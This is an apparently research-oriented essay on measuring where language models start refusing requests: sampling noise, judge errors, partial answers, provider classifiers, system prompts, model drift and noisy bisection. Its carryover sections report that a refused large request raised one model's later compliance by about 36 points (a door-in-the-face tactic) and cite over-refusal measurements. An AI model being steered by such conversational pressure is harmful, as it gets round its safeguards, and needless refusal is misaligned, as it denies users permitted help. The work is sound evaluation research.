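Larsen's models changed label on 5% to 12% of prompts even at temperature 0, where the same request should always get the same reply. Part of the cause is that computers round after each addition, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions, so one user's result can depend on how busy the server is. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can decide which one the model writes, and that choice affects the rest of the reply.

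A model's wording changes far more often than its decision to answer or refuse. In Larsen's runs at temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical replies for 17.6% of prompts (Llama 3.1 8B did so for 73.4%), but Qwen's label stayed the same for 90.8%. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) varied the batch conditions for three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. Automatic scoring flagged 0.51% of the safety labels as changed. A manual review of 63 apparent changes found that 17 were real and most of the others were artefacts, such as a refusal in different words. The corrected rate is about 0.16%. Kadadekar then reran 55 of the apparent changes. Ordinary server software reproduced 22 of them, and software whose arithmetic does not depend on batch size reproduced none.

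These low averages probably understate the problem for threshold measurement. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that such variation has a negligible effect on token probabilities near 0 or 1 but a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. If refusal depends on one or two early tokens, the variation affects requests near the threshold, where an adaptive method sends most of its queries. On an evaluator's own server, the choice of method can also change the arithmetic, because sending the whole ladder at once creates larger batches than sending one request at a time.

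### Repeats and rewordings

When replies hardly vary, repeating a request adds little. At temperature 0 and with perfectly stable arithmetic, the invented model would answer rung 9 every time and refuse rung 10 every time, so the evaluator would need only one reply to each. Some production models show part of this consistency at their default settings. When Jordan compared pairs of replies to the same request under the same conditions, 23.3% of GPT-5.6 sol's pairs were identical character for character, while the figure was under 0.7% for seven of the other eight models.

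Rewording a request produces new information, but each wording is a separate item with its own refusal probability. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's o3 model answered one version of a technical question in full and refused another version that asked for the same information.

Suppose an evaluator tests m wordings on a rung and collects n replies to each. The variance of the average refusal rate is

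σ_w²/m + σ_r²/(mn)

Here σ_w² is the variance of the refusal probability between wordings, and σ_r² is the average variance of a single reply around the refusal probability for its wording. Extra replies to the same wording shrink only the second term. Suppose the model refuses half of all possible wordings 20% of the time and the other half 80% of the time, so σ_w² = 0.09 and σ_r² = 0.16. The estimated refusal rate then has a standard error of 32 percentage points with twelve replies to one wording, and 14 with one reply to each of twelve wordings.

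Jordan's data show the same pattern. For Opus 5, the estimate of how much an earlier turn changes compliance had a margin of ±12.9 points with 60 requests and one reply per condition. The margin was wider, at ±19.4, with 10 requests and ten replies, even though that design uses more queries. Ten replies to each of the 60 requests reduced the margin only to ±8.6.

Mixing wordings also changes what the slope means. If a model switches abruptly on every wording but at a different rung for each, the average over wordings rises gradually. If those switching points follow a logistic distribution with scale 1, the average is exactly the invented curve with slope 1. A shallow slope can therefore mean that the model's replies vary when the same request is repeated, or that they stay the same for each request but depend on its phrasing. As with Gondil's three wordings, only repeats of the same wording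 can distinguish these cases.

### Labelling the reply

The simplest way to detect a refusal is to search the reply for phrases from a list. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a typical phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". They acknowledge that this does not check whether the reply is coherent or harmful.

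Jordan's screening of 7,664 prompts shows that phrase matching can overcount or undercount refusals. It counted 32.8% of GPT-5 mini's replies as refusals, while the two judge models agreed on a refusal for only 20.9%, because GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. It counted only 7.0% for Opus 5, compared with 11.5% by the judges' labels, because Opus 5 tends to open its refusals conversationally. As a result, GPT-5 mini refuses 4.7 times as often as Opus 5 by phrase matching, but 1.8 times as often by the judges' labels.

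A judge model can read the whole reply, but it needs rules for unclear cases. Jordan's rubric labels each reply as complied, partial, refused, or clarify, where clarify means that the reply only asks the user a question. A reply counts as complied if it gives the requested content under a different framing, but as refused if it offers to do a different task. If a request rests on a false premise and the model only corrects it, the reply counts as complied when the user asked a question and as refused when the user wanted a text built on that premise.

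Judges with the same rules still differ. Larsen had both Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku label 35,005 replies, and they agreed on 89.1%. Both called most replies refusals, so they would have agreed on about 71% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.62. The Llama judge labelled 2,520 replies as refused that Haiku labelled as partial or answered, while the reverse happened only 203 times. As a result, the refusal rate for the same replies was 87.0% with Llama as the judge and 80.4% with Haiku.

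A judge model can label identical replies differently. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical replies to each of 154 of the prompts, and Haiku gave mixed labels on 9 of these. For Llama 3.1 8B, this happened on 1 of 643 prompts. Haiku ran at its default temperature of 1, so a lower setting would probably reduce this noise.

### How judge errors change the curve

Let a be the share of answers that the judge labels as refusals, and b the share of refusals that it labels as answers. If the true refusal probability is P, the evaluator observes

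P_obs = a + (1 − a − b) · P

This has the same form as the refusal curve with lapse rates, so labels alone cannot separate a judge's errors from a model's lapses. The observed curve runs from a to 1 − b, and at every point it is less steep than the true one by the factor 1 − a − b. It crosses 50% where the true probability is (0.5 − a)/(1 − a − b). Equal error rates leave the crossing where it was, and unequal ones move it. The shifts below assume the invented curve with slope 1:

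| Source of the error rates | a | b | Steepness kept | Shift of the 50% point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, equal errors | 10% | 10% | 80% | none |
| Jordan's judges against a human reader | 24% | 2% | 74% | 0.6 rungs toward mild |
| Larsen's Llama judge against Haiku | 37% | 1% | 63% | 1.3 rungs toward mild |

The rates for Jordan's judges come from 100 replies that Jordan labelled without seeing the judges' verdicts. The two judges had agreed on 89 of these, and their verdict matched Jordan's label on 81 of the 89. Seven of the eight errors were answers that the judges had called refused or partial. The 24% is rough because it rests on only 29 answers, from a sample weighted toward hard cases. The figures for the Llama judge are measured against Haiku's verdicts, which nobody has shown to be correct, and count partial replies as answers.

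All three calculations also assume the same error rates on every rung. The rates probably differ, since few judges would mistake an ordinary answer to a mild question for a refusal. For the threshold, only the rates near the 50% point matter, so people should check a sample of labels there. With good estimates of a and b, the evaluator can recover the true probability as (P_obs − a)/(1 − a − b). Without them, the evaluator should at least use the same judge for every model and version in a comparison, though that judge may still misread one model's style more often than another's.

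### Partial answers

Judges disagree most about replies that help only a little. The Llama judge agreed with Haiku on only 47% of the 3,954 replies that Haiku called partial in Larsen's data. How these replies are counted also changes how unstable the models look. With three labels, an average of 24.9% of prompts changed label across the four models. That fell to 17.8% when partial replies were counted as answers and 11.4% when they were counted as refusals.

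Some newer models give partial answers by design. Yuan and colleagues describe safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5. OpenAI's earlier training taught models to either comply or refuse, depending on the user's apparent intent. Safe-completion training scores each reply from 0 to 1 for helpfulness (h) and for safety (s), and the reward is their product, h · s. A reply with a safety score of 0 gets no reward, however helpful it is, and a bare refusal gets little because it is unhelpful. The model learns three kinds of reply: a full answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal with a reason and safer alternatives.

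In a controlled comparison on malicious prompts, this training raised the helpfulness of the safe replies by more than one point on a four-point scale, where a bare refusal scores 1 and partial help or concrete alternatives score 3. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that, like OpenAI's, replaces bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives. It proposes a method meant to make replies more constructive without moving the refusal boundary.

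For a model trained this way, the amount of usable detail may shrink gradually as severity rises, and a yes-or-no label hides that. An ordinal model keeps all three labels by using two thresholds, t₁ ≤ t₂, with F again the logistic function:

P(partial or refused at x) = F(k(x − t₁))

P(refused at x) = F(k(x − t₂))

The chance of a partial reply is the difference between the two. With invented values t₁ = 8, t₂ = 11 and k = 1, the replies divide as follows:

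| Rung | 6 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered | 88% | 50% | 27% | 12% | 5% | 1% |
| Partial | 11% | 45% | 61% | 61% | 45% | 11% |
| Refused | 1% | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 88% |

An evaluator who counts partial replies as refusals will report a threshold of 8 (t₁), and one who counts them as answers will report 11 (t₂) from the same replies. The gap between the two thresholds is also informative. If a model moves from flat refusals to safe completions, t₂ could rise while t₁ stays the same. An evaluator who measured only t₂ would then conclude that the model had become looser, and one who measured only t₁ would see no change.

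The equations give both curves the same slope. If the slopes differed, the curves would cross and the formula would give a negative chance of a partial reply. The evaluator should therefore check the shared slope against the data. Estimating the two thresholds also requires a judge that can recognise partial replies consistently, and Larsen's two judges could not.

### Refusals that the model did not write

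The reply may not come from the model. Jordan distinguishes three layers: a provider's classifier that stops a request before or during generation, a refusal that the model writes, and a filter that removes finished output. Information returned with each reply, such as the reason generation stopped, shows which layer acted.

Providers use these layers very unevenly. Over the 7,664 screening prompts, Opus 5 had 794 classifier blocks and wrote 790 refusals of its own. GPT-5.6 sol had 146 blocks, while Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini had none. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the classifier blocked 17.4% of the requests to Opus 5 and the model refused another 6.2%. If blocks were counted as refusals, the classifier would account for 73.7% of what looked like the model's over-refusal.

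The two layers have separate curves, and a user meets their combination. If the classifier blocks a request with probability C, and the model refuses what gets through with probability P, the service refuses with probability

1 − (1 − C)(1 − P)

Suppose both curves have a threshold of 9.3 and a slope of 1, and their errors are independent. The service reaches 50% at rung 8.4, so it is stricter than either layer alone. Retraining the model or adjusting the classifier can move this combined threshold, and separate records of each layer are needed to tell which change moved it.

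Routing can also cause refusals to be miscounted. When Claude Fable 5 launched, flagged requests went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic told users whenever this happened. A judge that sees only the text would label Opus's reply as an answer, although Fable 5 had not given it. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the conversation then stays on the Opus model unless the user switches back, so later trials in the same conversation would measure the wrong model. Developers who use the programming interface get no automatic switch unless they set one up. When a request is blocked there, the interface returns a technically successful response with a stop reason, so a script that looks only for error messages would miss the block.

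An evaluator therefore needs to record which model replied and whether a classifier intervened. A service that sends some requests to a weaker model has one threshold at which users lose the stronger model and another, probably higher, at which no model answers. The second is closer to what most users mean by "refusal", but a researcher who needs the stronger model will care about the first.

### Reading refusal from token probabilities

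With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, the evaluator can read the probabilities directly instead of sampling replies. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* defines refusal probability as the total probability that a model gives to a preset list of refusal responses. A simpler version adds up the probabilities of first tokens that are typical of refusals.

A sampled reply shows only whether the model refused that time, whereas this method gives the probability of refusal. Suppose it returns 43% for rung 9 and 67% for rung 10 on the invented ladder. In log-odds these are about −0.3 and +0.7, and a straight line between them crosses zero at 9.3, the true threshold. Finding it this way takes two queries, where sampling replies would take many. The probability can also reveal changes that don't show in ordinary replies. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* reports that the refusal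 probability of a normal prompt reached about 10% while a small model was being fine-tuned. A user at temperature 0 would not have noticed, because the most likely reply was still an answer.

The method measures how a reply is likely to begin, and the rest of the reply may differ. A model that apologises and then answers, as GPT-5 mini does, would appear stricter than it is, and one that refuses conversationally, as Opus 5 does, would appear more lenient than it is. The list of refusal responses must fit the model, and it can't cover partial answers because they have no typical opening. Reasoning models write out their thinking before they reply, so the probability at the start of the reply depends on that thinking and changes from run to run. The probability also applies to only one wording of the request, so the evaluator still has to test several.

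Because of these problems, token probabilities are most useful after calibration. The evaluator samples full replies on a few rungs around the apparent threshold, labels them, and checks that the share of refusals matches the probability read from the tokens. Token probabilities are mostly unavailable for closed models, and they don't show what a separate classifier would block.

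## How do earlier turns and surrounding text move the threshold?

A language model's reply depends on everything in its context, including the developer's instructions and the conversation so far. The same request can therefore have a different refusal probability ten turns into a conversation than at the start. Carryover is the effect of an earlier turn on a later reply. It can produce hysteresis, a difference between the thresholds found when severity rises and when it falls. For example, a thermostat that switches the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 has hysteresis. At 20 degrees the heating may be on or off, depending on whether the temperature has been rising or falling.

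### A simple model of carryover

The simplest way to include carryover is to add one term to the refusal curve. Leaving lapses aside, and writing logit P for the log-odds of P:

logit P(refuse) = k(x − t) + c·r

Here r is +1 if the model refused the previous request, −1 if it answered, and 0 on the first turn. The number c sets the strength of the carryover. The curve crosses 50% where the right-hand side is zero, which gives a threshold of t − c/k after a refusal and t + c/k after an answer. The two thresholds differ by 2c/k.

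On the invented 16-rung ladder, with t = 9.3 and k = 1, if c is 1.5, the threshold is 7.8 after a refusal and 10.8 after an answer, a gap of three rungs. At rung 9, the model refuses 43% of the time in a fresh conversation, 77% of the time after a refusal, and 14% of the time after an answer. If k were 4, a steeper slope, the same c would produce a gap of only 0.75 rungs.

This produces hysteresis. In a conversation that climbs the ladder, the model has answered every request before its first refusal, so the threshold is 10.8. In one that descends from the top, the threshold is 7.8 until the first answer.

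A positive c means the model tends to repeat what it last did (persistence). A negative c means that a refusal makes the next refusal less likely, and an answer makes a refusal more likely (contrast). With c = −1.5, the two thresholds swap places.

### Do refusals persist?

In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) tested whether three open models of 8 to 20 billion parameters tend to keep refusing after a refusal and keep answering after an answer. They took questions from two public sets of sensitive requests, SORRY-Bench and Do-Not-Answer, and generated 100 conversations of 20 turns for each combination of model and question set. They labelled the replies by searching for refusal phrases and treated each conversation as a Markov chain with two states, "refused" and "answered", in which the next state depends only on the current one. They counted how often each state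 followed itself.

If the last reply made no difference, the chance of a refusal would be the same after a refusal as after an answer, and the two "repeat" probabilities would add up to exactly 1. (Their sum is the trace of the chain's transition matrix.) Averaged over the three models, the results were:

| Questions | Refusal after refusal | Answer after answer | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench, similar questions together | 0.90 | 0.67 | 1.57 |
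| Do-Not-Answer, similar questions together | 0.89 | 0.70 | 1.59 |
| SORRY-Bench, shuffled | 0.75 | 0.34 | 1.09 |
| Do-Not-Answer, shuffled | 0.68 | 0.35 | 1.04 |

Simhi and colleagues conclude from the sums near 1.6 that refusal carries over strongly, more than factual errors or flattery do. But to make the conversations coherent, they followed each question with the most similar one still unused. Similar questions tend to be similarly severe, so even a model with no carryover would refuse them in runs. Suppose such a model met ten questions it always refuses, then three it always answers, and the pattern repeated. After a refusal, the model would refuse again 9 times in 10, and after an answer, it would answer again 2 times in 3, which almost exactly matches the SORRY-Bench figures.

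Shuffling the questions removes this problem, because neighbouring questions no longer share a level of severity. The sums then fall most of the way to 1, and the small remaining excess is about as large as the variation between models. This is good evidence against strong carryover between unrelated requests in these models. It doesn't show whether carryover occurs between related requests, because shuffling also separates questions on the same topic. The sums would fall either if carryover worked only within a topic, which is how Simhi and colleagues interpret the result, or if there had never been much carryover.

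A better test in the same paper holds the question fixed. Simhi and colleagues cut the pool to 200 questions so that the same question came up in several conversations with Llama 3.1 8B, sometimes after a refusal and sometimes after an answer. The model was about 17 percentage points more likely to refuse a SORRY-Bench question after a refusal than after an answer. For Do-Not-Answer, the difference was about 5 points. In the carryover model, these differences correspond to c of roughly 0.4 and 0.2, or gaps of about 0.7 and 0.4 rungs on the invented curve. So there is probably some persistence, but far less than a sum of 1.6 suggests. The earlier question still varied, however, and a severe one might make the model more likely to refuse the next question whether or not it refused the severe one.

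Every conversation in Simhi and colleagues' experiments opened with a sample exchange in which the assistant refused, so none started from an answer. They found that replies two and three turns back also had an effect, though a smaller one than the last reply. They also found that the internal states at the start of refusals and answers lie far apart (34 to 67 degrees, against 6 to 14 for correct and incorrect facts), and they describe this as a trap that holds the model in place. But shuffling left these angles almost unchanged while the sums collapsed, so the angles seem to measure how differently a model represents refusing and answering rather than carryover.

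### Jordan's experiment

Jordan controlled the earlier turn directly, building on a 1975 field experiment with people. In that experiment, 50.0% of those who had first refused a larger request agreed to a smaller one, against 16.7% of those asked only for the smaller one. Psychologists call this the door-in-the-face technique. Jordan wrote 60 items, each pairing a small request with a large one. The small request asked for one negative opinion about a class of institutions, such as which airline has the worst safety culture. The large request asked the model to rank every member of the class, call the ranking objectively correct, and insult anyone who disagreed.

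Nine production models received every small request under four conditions, ten times each:

- in a fresh conversation;
- after a neutral factual question about the same class of institutions, which the model normally answered;
- after the item's own large request, which the model normally refused;
- after a large request from an unrelated item, also normally refused.

The table gives compliance with the small request. A reply counted as compliance only if both judge models labeled it that way. The last column comes from a second run with its own baseline of fresh conversations.

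| Model | Fresh | After an answered question | After its own refused large request | Change after an unrelated refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% | +16.8 points |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% | +0.3 |
| Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% | +10.7 |
| Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% | −6.5 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% | −30.5 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% | −23.8 |
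| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% | −12.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% | −25.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% | −11.8 |

Refusing a large request earlier in the conversation raised later compliance by 36.5 points on Opus 5 and lowered it by 23.0 points on Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the two models behaved almost alike in fresh conversations. A second run of both conditions gave changes of +38.3 and −25.2 points, so sampling noise does not explain the opposite effects. Answering an earlier question lowered compliance on all nine models, by an average of 17.8 points.

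The one-term carryover model can describe Opus 5 but not Gemini 3.1 Pro. If everything short of compliance counts as refusal, Opus 5's log-odds of refusal rose by about 1.2 after an answer and fell by about 1.5 after a refusal, which is contrast with c near −1.4. Gemini's rose by about 3.8 after an answer and by about 2.9 after a refusal. No value of c gives a rise in both cases. The model needs another term, d, for the effect of having any earlier turn at all:

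logit P(refuse) = k(x − t) + d + c·r (from the second turn on)

For Gemini, d is about 3.4 and c is about −0.5, while for Opus 5, d is close to zero. These figures are rough because they come from averages over 60 different requests.

Even this version leaves out how the two requests are related. Every model complied more often after the item's own refused request than after an unrelated refused request, by 0.7 to 22.8 points. In a descending run of a severity ladder, each request is a milder version of the one just refused. On Jordan's items, a descending run would therefore probably give a higher threshold than fresh conversations for Opus 5, and a lower one for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

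### How far Jordan's results reach

All 60 items follow one template, and Jordan says that the estimates support no claim beyond this family of requests. Results on other requests support this caution. Six of the models also went through the four conditions with benchmark requests that each had sometimes refused and sometimes answered. The gain on Opus 5 disappeared (−13.3 points over 30 requests, with an interval that includes zero), as did the drop after an answered question, and no model gained significantly. Compliance was again lower after an unrelated refusal. Benchmark requests mostly ask for usable content, while Jordan's items ask for opinions, and Jordan's rewriting test suggests that this difference matters a great deal.

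The effect also varied across items in the family. On 29 of the 60 items, the refused large request raised compliance on Opus 5 and lowered it on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but on most of the others, compliance did not change for at least one of the two models. A single c for a whole ladder may therefore average over rungs with quite different effects.

Opus 5 often did not fully refuse the "refused" large request. Both judges called its reply a refusal in only 57.5% of conversations, and in many of the rest the model had already supplied part of the ranking. Opus 5 complied with the small request 42.3% of the time after a clean refusal, and at least 97% of the time otherwise. Restricting the comparison to clean refusals still leaves a gain of 27 to 34 points, depending on how the items are weighted. But coding the earlier reply as +1 or −1 clearly loses information, since Opus 5 almost always answered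 the small request after partly answering the large one.

Jordan also points out that no condition included an unrelated question that the model answered. The answered question was always on the same topic as the small request, so we can't tell how much of the drop after an unrelated refusal comes from the refusal and how much from the change of subject.

### Longer conversations

Jordan's conversations had at most two requests. In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) tested over-refusal in longer ones. They wrote 20 prompts for each of 30 scenarios, such as a student preparing for a debate in an ethics course. The prompts are acceptable within their scenario, though many would look unsafe outside it. DeepSeek-R1, the best of four open models, fully complied with an average of 70% of prompts over the first five turns and 56% over all twenty, which means about 51% over turns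 6 to 20. Qwen2-VL averaged just under 40% over the first five turns and 27% over all twenty.

The models saw the scenario's description only on the first turn. After that, they received the new prompt and up to four of their own most recent replies, so by turn 6 even their first reply was gone. A prompt that is safe only within its scenario should draw more refusals once the models can no longer see the scenario. The experiment shows that losing context can lower compliance, but it doesn't show whether models grow more cautious over a long conversation when they can still read all of it.

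Results on agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, also show no general trend. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compared refusal rates on one set of harmful tasks in a single-turn and a multi-turn format. Across eight models, the two rates differed by 6.3 percentage points on average. Four models refused more in the single-turn format and the other four refused more in the multi-turn format. The formats also differed in their prompts and tools, so this is a weak test of how earlier turns affect refusal, but it is still a reason not to correct single-turn thresholds by a fixed amount.

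### System prompts

Most deployed models also read a system prompt, which is instructions that the developer places before the conversation. In the simplest case, the system prompt adds a constant s to the log-odds of refusal, which moves the threshold by −s/k rungs. Cutting a request's refusal rate from 50% to 25% means lowering the log-odds by 1.1, which moves the threshold by 1.1 rungs on the invented curve.

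System prompts can raise or lower a model's refusal rate. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026), a short system prompt that stated the task halved Llama 3.3 70B's refusals on a selection of criminal-law prompts. The selection favoured prompts that had already drawn refusals or disclaimers, so the effect would differ on an ordinary mix. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) reports that system prompts stressing safety increased refusals on three sets of harmless prompts.

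Models differ greatly in how much the system prompt changes their refusal rates. In a side test for their biology benchmark, Weidener and colleagues sent 36 of their prompts to five models under four framings. One had no system prompt, one described the model as a researcher who should watch for misuse, one described the user as a credentialed researcher, and one told the model to refuse when in doubt. The refusal rates of the two Claude models varied by at most 6.7 percentage points across the framings. The other three models' rates varied by 26.7 to 86.7 points, mostly because of the instruction to refuse when in doubt. Nearly all of the Claude refusals came from the provider's content filter, which may not depend on the system prompt.

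A threshold depends on the system prompt as well as the model, so two evaluators who use different system prompts may get different thresholds for the same model even if both measure perfectly. Jordan used the same one-line system prompt in every conversation, which keeps the comparison between conditions fair. But we can't infer from these results what the thresholds would be in a company's own product, where the instructions may run to many pages.

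### Changes to the deployed model

The model itself can also change during a study, because providers update models and server software without always changing the name that evaluators send requests to. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 endpoints (a model as served by one provider) from ten providers for over four months. Every hour they sent the prompt "x" and recorded the probabilities for the first token of the reply. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing has been updated, so the researchers flagged a change only when the averages jumped far beyond an endpoint's usual variation.

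Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints and none on OpenAI's 19, a rate of 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. If that rate is constant, a month-long study would have a 7% chance of including a change, and two measurements taken a year apart would have a 58% chance of a change between them. Rates for individual providers ranged from zero to 2.2 a year. No provider confirmed a change. Of the four whose responses the researchers describe, two declined to give details and two did not reply. The method can't show what changed. A detected change could come from new hardware, a new system prompt or a retrained model, and it might not affect refusals.

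There is also some evidence that behaviour changes over time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

An evaluator can guard against such changes with little extra work. If the study compares two models, their trials should alternate so that any change over time affects both alike. The evaluator can also repeat a few fixed rungs near the threshold at the start and end of the study. With fifty trials on rung 9 each time, the difference in refusal rate would have a standard error of 10 percentage points, or about 0.4 rungs on the invented curve, which is enough to catch a large shift but not a small one. If an endpoint returns token probabilities, tracking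 them hourly is far more sensitive, and Chauvin and colleagues put the cost at $0.14 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices.

### A staircase inside one conversation

A staircase raises severity after an answer and lowers it after a refusal. If the evaluator runs one as a single conversation, asking for a little more or a little less each time, each reply both determines the next rung and changes the threshold at which the model will judge it. Running a staircase that moves one rung at a time on the invented model shows what can happen.

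With persistence (c = 1.5), answers make further answers more likely, so the staircase climbs to about rung 11 before the model refuses. Refusals then bring it down to about rung 8. The average stays near 9.3 only because the two effects are equal and opposite. The wide swings also make the curve look shallower than it is.

With contrast (c = −1.5), the staircase tends to get stuck. After answering rung 9, the model has a 77% chance of refusing rung 10 and then answering rung 9 again, compared with 38% without carryover. The staircase then alternates between these two rungs, which makes the threshold estimate seem very precise. It can also alternate between rungs 8 and 9 in much the same way, so the result depends partly on which pair it reaches.

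If earlier turns have a general effect (d = 1.5 and c = 0), the staircase settles around 7.8, while the threshold in fresh conversations is 9.3. The difference would not be detectable from the run alone, because earlier turns affect every trial except the first.

A model may combine all three patterns. The staircase result is then an average of the thresholds for different histories, weighted by how often each history came up. These weights depend on the starting rung and the step size as well as on the model, so two evaluators who choose different starting rungs or step sizes could get different numbers from the same model.

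Starting a new conversation for every trial avoids this, because r and d are then zero and the trials estimate only t. But the result applies only to requests that open a conversation. For Opus 5 on Jordan's items, compliance was 29% in fresh conversations, but a single earlier exchange could lower it to 11% or raise it to 66%. People often reach a sensitive request after several turns, so a threshold from fresh conversations may describe their experience poorly. It is still the best baseline if the evaluator reports it as a fresh-conversation threshold, with the system prompt and the date.

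### Measuring hysteresis on purpose

To learn how much history matters, an evaluator can vary it deliberately. A suitable design uses one ladder, one system prompt and one judge, with four kinds of run mixed together in time:

- fresh runs, in which each request opens its own conversation;
- rising runs, in which one conversation climbs the ladder from rung 1;
- falling runs, in which one conversation descends from rung 16;
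- shuffled runs, in which one conversation goes through the rungs in a new random order each time.

The fresh runs estimate t and k. The rising and falling runs show whether direction matters, and the shuffled runs show the effect of having earlier turns when severity has no trend. With t = 9.3, k = 1 and effects of size 1.5, the thresholds would be:

| Pattern | Fresh | After an answer (rising) | After a refusal (falling) |
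|---|---|---|---|
| No carryover | 9.3 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| Persistence (c = 1.5) | 9.3 | 10.8 | 7.8 |
| Contrast (c = −1.5) | 9.3 | 7.8 | 10.8 |
| Any earlier turn raises refusal (d = 1.5) | 9.3 | 7.8 | 7.8 |

An evaluator who stops each run at the first switch and takes the midpoint between the last two rungs as the threshold will get the wrong answer even when there is no carryover. A rising run could be refused early on any rung, so on the invented curve it stops at 8.5 on average, while a falling run stops at 10.1. The evaluator would report a contrast of 1.6 rungs in a model that has none. With real persistence of three rungs, the same procedure would report a gap of only 1.4.

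To correct for this, the evaluator can simulate rising and falling runs from the fresh curve, find the gap expected without carryover, and compare it with the observed gap. Twenty rising and twenty falling conversations take between 300 and 400 requests and estimate the gap with a standard error of about 0.5 rungs, small enough to detect three rungs of persistence easily. Alternatively, the evaluator can fit the equation with c and d to every individual reply, which avoids the bias because the fit uses the probability of each reply given the ones before it. Replies within a conversation depend on each other, so the evaluator should estimate uncertainty by resampling whole conversations.

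In these runs, as in the work of Simhi and colleagues, refusals mostly follow severe requests, so estimates of c mix the effect of the last reply with the effect of the last request. The evaluator can separate the two by using rungs near the threshold, where the model sometimes answers and sometimes refuses the same wording. The evaluator can send rung 9 many times, keep both answered and refused conversations, and continue each with the same next request. Since everything the user wrote is identical, any consistent difference in the next reply must come from what the model wrote. Adding conversations that begin with an unrelated, harmless question would fill the gap in Jordan's design and show how much effect a change of subject has on its own.

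## Why does bisection go wrong, and how do staircase methods correct it?

When every trial starts a new conversation, the chance of refusal depends only on the rung, and the evaluator can use earlier replies to choose the next rung. The obvious method is bisection, in which the evaluator tests the middle rung, finds out which half contains the switch, tests the middle of that half, and continues. Each query halves the number of remaining possibilities, so four queries should identify one of 16.

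On the invented ladder (a logistic curve with threshold 9.3 and slope 1), the possibilities are the 16 gaps where the model could switch, from below rung 1 to between rungs 15 and 16. The right gap is between rungs 9 and 10. Bisection reaches it only if the model gives the more likely reply four times running:

| Query | Rung 8 | Rung 12 | Rung 10 | Rung 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reply | answer | refusal | refusal | answer |
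| Probability | 0.786 | 0.937 | 0.668 | 0.574 |

The product of these probabilities is 0.283, so bisection finds the right gap in about 28% of runs. Its results spread out as follows:

| Reported gap | Below 7 | 7–8 | 8–9 | 9–10 | 10–11 | 11–12 | Above 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of runs | 3% | 19% | 21% | 28% | 21% | 4% | 5% |

One cause is that bisection never revisits rungs it has ruled out. Suppose the model refuses rung 8, as it does 21% of the time. Every later query then goes to a milder rung. The model will probably answer rungs 4, 6 and 7, and bisection will report a switch between 7 and 8. A model with a threshold of 7.5 would usually give the same four replies, so the evaluator can't detect the mistake from them.

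The other cause is that errors are most likely near the threshold, where the search ends up. A reply points the wrong way 6% of the time on rung 12 but 43% of the time on rung 9. A steeper curve reduces the problem. With a slope of 4, bisection would succeed in 72% of runs, and with a model that never varied it would always succeed. Waeber, Frazier and Henderson say in *Probabilistic Bisection Search for Stochastic Root Finding* that on a continuous scale, where the halving can go on forever, plain bisection fails almost surely when replies are noisy.

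### Voting at each step

A simple repair is to send each rung several times and follow the majority. On the invented ladder this helps, but slowly:

| Replies per step | 1 | 3 | 5 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total queries | 4 | 12 | 20 | 100 |
| Runs that find the right gap | 28% | 40% | 47% | about 75% |

Voting uses the same number of queries at every step, although some steps need far more than others. One reply is usually enough on rung 12, but the evaluator would need about 120 replies on rung 9 for the majority to be right 95% of the time.

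Those 120 replies are probably unnecessary. The model refuses 43% of the time at rung 9, so placing the switch just below that rung instead of just above it is a minor error. A better method would use few queries on easy rungs, could return to an earlier rung, and would accept an answer that is close enough.

### Noisy binary search

Computer scientists and statisticians call this problem noisy binary search. The earliest version assumes that each reply is wrong with the same known probability wherever the query falls. Suppose this probability is 10%. Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański, in *Noisy (Binary) Searching*, give the information argument for the number of queries. Picking out one of 16 equally likely gaps takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits. A perfectly reliable reply to a well-placed query would supply 1 bit, but noise removes part of it:

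H(0.1) = −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 = 0.469 bits

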